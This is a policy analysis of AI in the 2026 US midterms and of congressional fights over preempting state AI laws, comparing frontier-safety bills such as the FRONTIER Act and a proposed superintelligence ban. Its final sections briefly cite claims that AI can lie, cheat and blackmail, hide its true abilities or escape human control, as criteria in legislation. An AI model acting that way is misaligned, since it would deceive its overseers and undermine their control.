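| Children | Tech Oversight (2026), in a letter to five House Democrats | State laws "protect children and teens from dangerous AI products" |
| Jobs | Sherrod Brown, Democrat, Ohio Senate | Husted said robots replacing Ohio's jobs was "not a bad thing" |
| Jobs | Leading the Future | National AI rules will create jobs |
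| Catastrophe | An advertisement in Montana | The safety researcher Paul Christiano warns that AI might cause human extinction |

Many messages fit more than one frame. Tech Oversight, for example, brought up billionaires, children and jobs in a single letter. It asked Democrats to reject Leading the Future's endorsement because the group's donors also backed Trump and because overriding state laws would harm children and workers.

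Tech Oversight's count is a poor measure of how often candidates mentioned job loss, because its researchers searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". They would have missed an advertisement in which a laid-off clerk blamed "artificial intelligence" unless she also used one of these terms. The count therefore probably overstates the share of messages about data centres. But other evidence also suggests that campaigns emphasised bills and tax breaks more than job loss. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee posts suggested messages online for outside groups, because it may not coordinate with them privately. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that these suggestions mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races, and concentrated on Republicans who had supported tax breaks for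 data-centre developers.

Tech Oversight argues that 130 campaigns must have separately found that this message worked, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. But the campaigns were not all working separately, and one that follows its national committee's advice or copies a popular line from a neighboring state adds little new evidence. Still, campaigns rarely spend this much on a subject they believe will lose them votes.

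Tomorrow Together's $4 million purchase was openly about AI but not mainly about work. The group attacked four House Republicans for a 2025 vote to block state AI regulation. In polls it commissioned in the four districts, Democrats led Republicans by seven to ten points on whom voters trusted to hold AI executives accountable. The AP-NORC poll had found hardly any difference nationally in which party people trusted to handle AI. The results may differ because of the districts or the question, since "hold AI executives accountable" suits the Democrats' message better than "handle AI".

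Republicans attacked the industry too, though less often. A super PAC aligned with Trump criticised Democrats for their links to data centres. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Some AI money went into defending the technology. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that a conservative group in Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group was asking voters to distrust whoever proposes the rules, much like conservatives who argue that job-loss forecasts are a pretext for redistribution.

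### Four candidates known for AI policy

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, announced their campaigns for the US House in the same week, more than a year before the election (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*). Both laws address frontier AI risk.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher, even though the side that wanted regulation had spent almost twice as much as the industry side. The result was not a clear victory for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's Democrats were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI rules.

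Neither side celebrated the result. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, published his comment with a reply from its own side, which said the super PAC must know it hadn't caused the loss. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Other legislators may also have learned from the primary that writing a safety law can bring millions of dollars of opposition, whether or not the money beat him.

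Bores had usually argued for his law on safety grounds. In an interview with The Up and Up, he compared AI developers that release a model after it fails their own safety tests to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and denied it. A voter can share this complaint about corporate dishonesty without having any view on jobs or superintelligence.

Wiener ran in California's 11th District, in San Francisco, which a Democrat was certain to hold. The general election therefore could not test whether his record on AI helped or hurt him against a Republican.

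Manny Rutinel had a much harder race, against a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel had sponsored Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination by software in decisions such as hiring and lending. In the primary, he received $977,000 of support from You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, according to White. Rutinel beat Evans, but Evans had won the seat in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so almost any national swing towards the Democrats would have been enough to unseat him.

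Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came closest to running on AI job loss. Curi reports that shortly before the election, El-Sayed called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and affordability. He also wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. His campaign therefore combined a popular fear about work with policies aimed at the most capable models, so people who voted for him because they feared for their jobs also helped elect a senator who would restrict frontier developers.

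El-Sayed beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, although Alliance for a Better Future had spent just over $1 million supporting Rogers. But Democrats already held the seat, and it was an unusually good year for them.

### A Democratic sweep

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Their gains included the first Democratic Senate win in Kansas since 1932.

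Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Tomorrow Together won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The difference may have more to do with party than with campaigning skill, because Tomorrow Together supports only Democrats, while Public First supports candidates of both parties.

Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive general election on which it spent the most. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

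By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money, and the side those super PACs backed had lost nine of them. White counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These results are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because more than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto super PACs in the Ohio Senate race. Excluding Ohio, crypto and AI super PACs together spent more on winners than on losers.

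Most of the AI money also went to losing sides, but the sums are far smaller. The AI spending that White lists race by race, which includes some from the primaries, comes to about $7.6 million on losing sides and $2.5 million on winning sides. Not all of the losing money came from opponents of regulation. Public First spent $960,000 of it on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican. Much of the winning money came from groups that wanted stricter rules.

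### Why the wave hides the effect of AI

A sweep by one party makes it hard to tell which of its messages worked. Suppose a Republican won a district by four points in 2024, and the country then swung eight points towards the Democrats. The Democratic candidate would win by four. She would win by five if her advertisements about AI gained her a point and by three if they cost her one, so her victory doesn't show whether they helped.

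The same problem affects Tomorrow Together's perfect record. If the wave alone gave each of its six candidates an 80% chance of winning, all six would win about 26% of the time if the races were independent, and more often than that because a national wave lifts candidates together. The industry's losses don't prove that voters punished AI companies, since the companies' allies had mostly backed Republicans in the close races.

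Random assignment would give a much better answer. A group planning to advertise in four districts could pick eight similar ones, advertise in four chosen at random, and compare the average swings in the two sets. But if swings typically vary by about three points from one district to the next, the advertisements would have to move the margin by around four points for their effect to stand out from that variation. A better experiment would show the advertisements only to randomly chosen neighbourhoods or households within each district, then compare how people voted there with how the rest voted. Campaigns run such experiments but usually keep the results private.

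Researchers could also predict each Democrat's margin from the district's past votes and the national swing, then use the existing results to check whether the candidates who campaigned on AI job loss beat their predicted margins by more than the others did. The comparison would still be imperfect, because candidates choose messages that suit their districts.

A cruder test compares the Republicans backed by Public First with those backed by Leading the Future. If many voters had cared about AI policy more than party, Public First's Republicans should have done better. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either group lost. There were few such races, but party seems to have mattered more than the candidates' positions on AI.

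Ballot measures avoid the problem of party loyalty because people vote on one question instead of a candidate. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local measures about data centres went against the data centres. That is strong evidence that voters in those places wanted to restrict them. But places that hold such votes have often already fought over a building project, so they may not be typical. The results also don't show whether people were worried about jobs, electricity bills or water.

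### Rival readings of the result

Before the election, industry-backed groups argued that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories that had other causes. Afterwards Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The industry was probably right that AI decided few races, but by the same reasoning its groups can't treat their wins in safe seats as public support for light regulation. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

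Supporters of regulation disagree about how much AI mattered in the midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped shape key races. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, say the effect on congressional results is unclear. They point out that more voters cited corruption or the cost of living as a major factor in their vote than cited AI and data centres.

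Hashim and colleagues take the middle position that AI added to broader worries about corruption, job loss and electricity bills but wasn't the main issue. They quote Brad Carson, who leads Public First and argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters" even when there are few of them. In one national poll they cite, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In a House race with 300,000 voters, that is fewer than 1,500 people. If all of them had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by less than one percentage point. Carson's argument therefore works for very close races but can't explain a national sweep.

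The libertarian Cato Institute has paid more attention to what the new Congress can pass. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) distinguishes AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and the election's consequences for policy. Cato's follow-up, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), argues that new members want heavy regulation, but that their need for a law that can survive Trump's veto leaves room for lighter regulation.

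Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks nearly the opposite, that strong legislation has become much more likely. Either prediction could be right even if AI affected no one's vote, because people who elected a Democrat over the war or the price of food still changed who will write AI law.

Voters did not necessarily choose what AI regulation should contain. Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI, since the party's winners came from very different states. A senator who blamed data centres for high electricity bills has made voters a promise about prices, and could still be free to vote either way on AI safety tests.

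Legislators may still change their behaviour because of what they believe happened. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage comes from legislators' fear of its money, and after Ohio they have less reason to fear it. Leading the Future may have lost some similar influence in South Carolina, though it still has just over $20 million to spend.

### Early moves towards 2028

Possible Democratic candidates for president began talking more about technology well before the midterms. Researchers at Upswing examined nearly 30,000 X posts from accounts associated with 21 potential contenders, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases between January and mid-October (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning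 issue heading into 2028*).

By then technology was the second most common topic in the press releases, after jobs and the economy. Much of the discussion was about data centres and banning phones in schools, so the increase is a poor measure of interest in AI job loss or catastrophic risk. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, commissioned the analysis and has an interest in presenting technology as an issue that wins votes.

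Democrats have not yet settled on an AI programme. Ten days after the election, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group was looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028. Tech Oversight warned the party that returning to Silicon Valley fundraisers and light regulation would betray its campaign promises and lose it votes in the next presidential election.

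Republicans have a harder choice, because many of their voters worry about AI while Trump embraces the industry. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump by calling loudly for state regulation. A Republican who wants to follow him could point to Doug Fiefia of Utah, who resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and then won election to the state senate.

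## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Republicans such as Ron DeSantis and Doug Fiefia disagree with Trump about how much states may regulate AI. Between June 2025 and June 2026, opponents of state regulation tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, the annual defence bill, an executive order and a bipartisan draft law. By early December 2026, Congress had not approved any override, and the executive order could only pressure states.

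### One state law under three kinds of override

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. California's legislature can currently respond by amending the law, for example to require every framework to include test results.

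A federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, would stop California from enforcing SB 53 or the amendment. Under a federal ceiling, Congress would write duties like those in SB 53 into federal law, and California could not add to them. A federal floor would set only a minimum, so California could still demand the test results.

| Question | Bare ban | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
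|---|---|---|---|
| Must xAI publish a framework? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May California also require test results? | No | No | Yes |
| Does xAI face the same rules in every state? | Yes, because there are none | Yes | No |

In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The June 2026 draft proposed federal rules that states could not exceed for three years. By November, one of its two main sponsors wanted the federal rules to be a minimum that states could add to.

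### The 99 to 1 vote

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill. It put states' federal broadband grants at stake. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn as the amendment's sponsors. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles.

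Blackburn said the moratorium could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", MeriTalk reports. Creators matter in her state, Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law against unauthorised AI copies of performers. According to PBS, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who spoke of states' rights, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium. Parents whose children had died after harm online also asked senators to remove it. Some Republicans worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted a federal transparency rule for frontier developers, had argued in the New York Times that ten years was too long when AI was advancing so fast.

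Unions objected too, though mainly over how employers treat current workers rather than over layoffs. In a joint letter in June, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions warned about worker surveillance, firing by algorithm and automated manipulation of wages.

Cruz and Blackburn had briefly agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted state laws on child safety and on performers' likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The deal thus offered something to two of the groups that opposed the moratorium, but gave unions nothing comparable. On 30 June the AFL-CIO told senators that this version was "dangerously worse" than the original. Blackburn abandoned the deal. She joined Cantwell and two other senators in proposing to strike the whole provision (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

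Senators liked state AI laws less than the lopsided result suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to publicly back a provision that was sure to lose.

### The defence bill

Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members of Congress who objected only to the AI clause would have had to vote against the whole defence bill to oppose it.

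On 20 November the AFL-CIO, writing for 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, called it "outrageous" that the industry was trying again only months after the Senate vote. It said an override would strip communities of the ability to protect workers and the public. State legislators and attorneys general also objected, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter that more than 100 groups later sent to congressional leaders. The defence bill text released on 7 December omitted preemption. Congress never voted on the clause, so no roll call shows who would have supported it.

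### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later, on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws deemed "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

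Even so, a lawsuit may lead a state to weaken its law before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by software. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. But the lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and the legislature had already postponed it.

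The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's 2024 act. EPIC responded that the commission has no such power, a dispute that only an act of Congress would settle.

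### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of such a statute, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had supported stronger oversight of AI. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan said she was moved by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed the draft.

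Its main duties applied to "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what these developers would have had to do:

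- Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, and deciding when to use or release it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model on its intended uses, its restrictions and the risks found.
- Report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
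- Hire a licensed auditor to check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

Fines could reach $1 million a day. A full year of fines at that rate would equal 73% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but less than 1% for one with $50 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million.

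In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois. The draft would simply remove a California law that makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

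The draft also had a section on workers. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer's notice would have to describe the software and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 exposed occupations and study a possible assistance programme, drawing on the one for workers who lost their jobs to imports. But the draft did not promise displaced workers any money. The federal notice law generally covers cuts of 50 or more jobs at one site, so an insurer that laid off only its forty clerks would not have to send the notice.

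### The sponsors' case

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that Americans' protection should not depend on their zip code, because the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50. They also argued that a single standard would give developers certainty, and that Congress can't prepare workers for changes to jobs if it isn't measuring them. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican backers, said that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

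The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Many workers worried about their jobs want to prevent that faster adoption.

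The patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for frontier safety than for AI law in general. The same trade group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on all kinds of subjects. But Bullock points out that the transparency rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical.

Bullock argues more convincingly for a federal law on the grounds that states lack the staff and powers to check what developers publish. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors may therefore compete for work by being lenient. Under a federal law, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards, take away a bad auditor's licence and require a fuller framework from xAI. But the department might not want to, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled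 scepticism about AI safety concerns.

### Why so many groups objected

The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions rejected the draft with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called it a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense and said it would block responsible state laws. Tom Perriello had made a similar argument about the giveaway when he compared preemption to NAFTA. On the sponsors' reading, however, most of the state laws that unions cared about would have survived, because the draft preserved general labour laws and rules on the use of AI.

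The unions' fear depended on how courts would interpret "development". The Demand Progress letter, which several large unions signed, argues that developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through how they train a model. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about its development. Critics of a California child-safety bill had already complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

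Bullock, who was friendlier to the draft, partly agrees. He cites a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from pigs that had been unable to walk. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. A court could treat a state rule on hiring software the same way if developers could comply only by retraining their models. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's new law and some California rules on automated decisions, both of which can affect hiring. The unions therefore had reason to worry about some workplace laws, even if the draft was far from a general ban on them.

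The Demand Progress letter adds that the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state attorney general with a small budget drop a case against an AI company instead of spending years arguing about what "development" means.

Consumer groups also doubted the federal rules. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen says the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. State attorneys general could sue too, but the federal government could freeze a state's case by filing its own. According to the Demand Progress letter, the draft would not make a single company's product safe. This criticism is mostly fair. Auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but Bullock found no clear penalty for a developer that ignored them.

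House Democrats rejected the draft on the day of its release. The co-chairs of the House AI Commission (2026), a Democratic group, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They added that many of the organisations they had consulted, including labour and industry groups, agreed that it could not even serve as a basis for productive talks. Bullock thought the rejection was misguided, since no federal bill on frontier safety had been more ambitious.

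The safety groups had the hardest choice, because the draft contained much of what they wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and supported the audits, but did not think they justified preempting the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded it would do more harm than good because the override was so broad.

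Some opponents did not share these worries. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets.

### A coalition that could block but not build

The groups that opposed the draft would have wanted very different replacements. The last column below is an inference from their public statements.

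| Who objected | Main objection | What might have won them over |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | It blocks state laws and favours AI companies over workers | Federal protection for workers that states could add to |
| Consumer and child-safety groups | Companies could use it to challenge almost any state AI law | Stronger federal rules on every subject it overrides |
| Safety groups | It overrides far more than it replaces | An override limited to frontier safety |
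| Chip Roy | Washington should not override the states | Probably nothing |
| NetChoice | Audits threaten trade secrets | An override without the audits |

Suppose that 45 members of a 100-member chamber want to override state AI laws. Of the other 55, 25 want protection for workers, 15 want protection for children and 15 want Washington to leave AI to the states. The 55 can defeat any override, but a national law that protects workers and children would get only 40 votes, because the 15 who want to leave AI to the states would join the 45 in voting against it.

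The real coalition did agree on one principle, that federal law should set a floor that states can build on. This position appears in the Demand Progress letter and in a joint statement from the Economic Policy Institute, signed by groups including the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation. However, the principle only settles who may add rules, not whether the federal minimum should cover audits of frontier models, firing by algorithm, cloned voices or all of these. Senator Warner's July proposals, which combined a fund for displaced workers with mandatory safety tests, came close to a package for both unions and safety groups, but offered nothing to someone like Roy.

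The coalition's members also had little need to agree. If Congress passes nothing, states keep their powers, and each group can pursue its own law in a friendly state. This suits unions, which can win a layoff law in California without help from Texas, but is less useful to safety groups if Bullock is right that only the federal government can run serious audits.

The sponsors' next bill separated some of these groups. On 23 July they introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act, which limited the override to new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* contains praise from nine organisations, including the safety group Encode AI and Bullock's institute, but no unions. Bullock called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". It also dropped the draft's layoff notices and job forecasts, so it offered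 unions even less than before. Unions' absence from a press release doesn't prove that they opposed the bill, but safety groups clearly gained more from the revision.

### After the election

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and the House had not voted on it by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

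On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. California could require xAI's test results after all. This gives the coalition what it had asked for but abandons much of the sponsors' original case for one standard. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the industry would accept a floor, since it might leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they face now. Obernolte would also have to give Republicans a reason to support it, and Trump could veto it.

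Trahan had not released the full text, so it was unclear who would decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose federal law required developers to show their test results to an auditor in confidence, while California required them to publish the results. Publishing them would tell the public more about a model's dangers but might also help someone exploit those dangers. A developer and the state could each claim that its preferred rule was more protective, and a court would have to decide.

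## What job-loss politics has done for and to frontier-risk bills

Unions and AI safety groups both opposed the Great American AI Act in June 2026, but they wanted different laws instead. Fear of job loss could affect the chances of frontier-risk legislation in four ways, and each should produce distinct evidence in the public record.

| Possible effect | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Fear for jobs brings new votes for safety bills | Legislators who work on jobs start to sponsor safety bills and give jobs as a reason |
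| It diverts effort to other bills | Bills on layoffs or data centres advance while safety bills sit in committee |
| It makes safety look like one party's cause | Sponsors come from one party, and the other party's voters turn against safety rules |
| It overloads safety bills | Safety bills pick up demands about work, and opponents cite those demands when they reject them |

More than one of these could be happening at once. Congress has not held a floor vote on any of the frontier-risk bills discussed here, so the evidence comes from their texts, sponsors, committee records and speeches supporting them.

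### Testing, auditing and counting layoffs

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley introduced with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. One that took part could release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules.

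The bill does mention work. Officials would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of "adverse AI incident", including loss of control, use as a weapon and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A laboratory can't test whether a model will damage the labour market in the way it can test whether the model will help someone make a nerve agent, because the damage depends on how many employers buy the model and what they then do with their staff. Fear for jobs probably didn't bring Hawley to the subject, since he and Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, long before employers were citing AI in large numbers of layoffs.

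The FRONTIER Act leaves work out altogether. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, as listed in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that has trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when releasing it.
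- One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must hire a licensed verifier that can see unredacted records at any time.

According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 90 days and renew the suspension on a new finding. This power is much stronger than any in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

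Mass unemployment would not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's text, posted by Trahan's office, sets much the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as the June draft. All the harm must come from a single incident, which must also involve help with a weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or escape from human control. Software that put a million clerks out of work would meet none of these conditions. The layoffs might even help the developer's case. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill's definitions don't specify what counts as a benefit, so a developer could try to include the wages its customers save.

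The layoff-reporting bill from Hawley and Mark Warner addresses job loss but would impose no safety duties on AI developers. Large companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled. The count of unfilled positions would be especially useful because the payroll evidence suggests that employers have mostly cut back on hiring young people.

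| Measure | Sponsors | Main duty | Job loss | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation bill, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers join federal testing | One of the harms to test for | Not passed |
| Layoff-reporting bill, 2025 | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Employers report AI layoffs | Its whole subject | Not passed |
| Data-centre moratorium, 2026 | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | No new AI data centres until other laws pass | Those laws must prevent displacement | Not passed |
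| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | None | In committee |
| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban, pause and federal approval | None in the sponsors' summary | Not passed |
| SB 53, California | Wiener (D) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bores (D) and others | Safety frameworks, incident reports | None | Signed in December 2025 |

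The federal bills that require tests, audits or reports have sponsors from both parties, whether or not they mention jobs, while the two that would stop companies from building something have sponsors only on the left. A bill's strictness therefore seems to affect its bipartisan support more than whether it mentions jobs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern in the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed.

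Job language doesn't explain why the federal bills have stalled either. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, which tracks the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, showed no action by June 2026 after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had championed the moratorium on state AI laws and had little reason to advance a federal testing programme. The FRONTIER Act has no job provisions, and it has stalled too. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred it to two committees, either of which could hold it up.

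### What the superintelligence ban covers

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts an AI system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

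The word "match" sets a low threshold because it includes AI that is only as good as people, while superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a narrower definition, covering only systems that match or exceed people in most domains, work on their own for long periods, and are potentially able to change themselves in ways that could escape human control.

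Suppose a model drafts contracts, writes software and reads X-rays as well as professionals do, but can't modify itself. It would not be superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, but it might be under Sanders and Casar's, depending on how a court read "a broad range". The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that their ban would criminalize AI that already exists. That is a serious objection to the definition, though the sponsors evidently didn't intend that result, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and hoped for medical breakthroughs.

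Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Deception is the hardest of these to define. Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI could already lie, cheat and blackmail, and if a single lie to a user were enough, the ban could cover most chatbots. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a more usable test, based on whether a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its true abilities.

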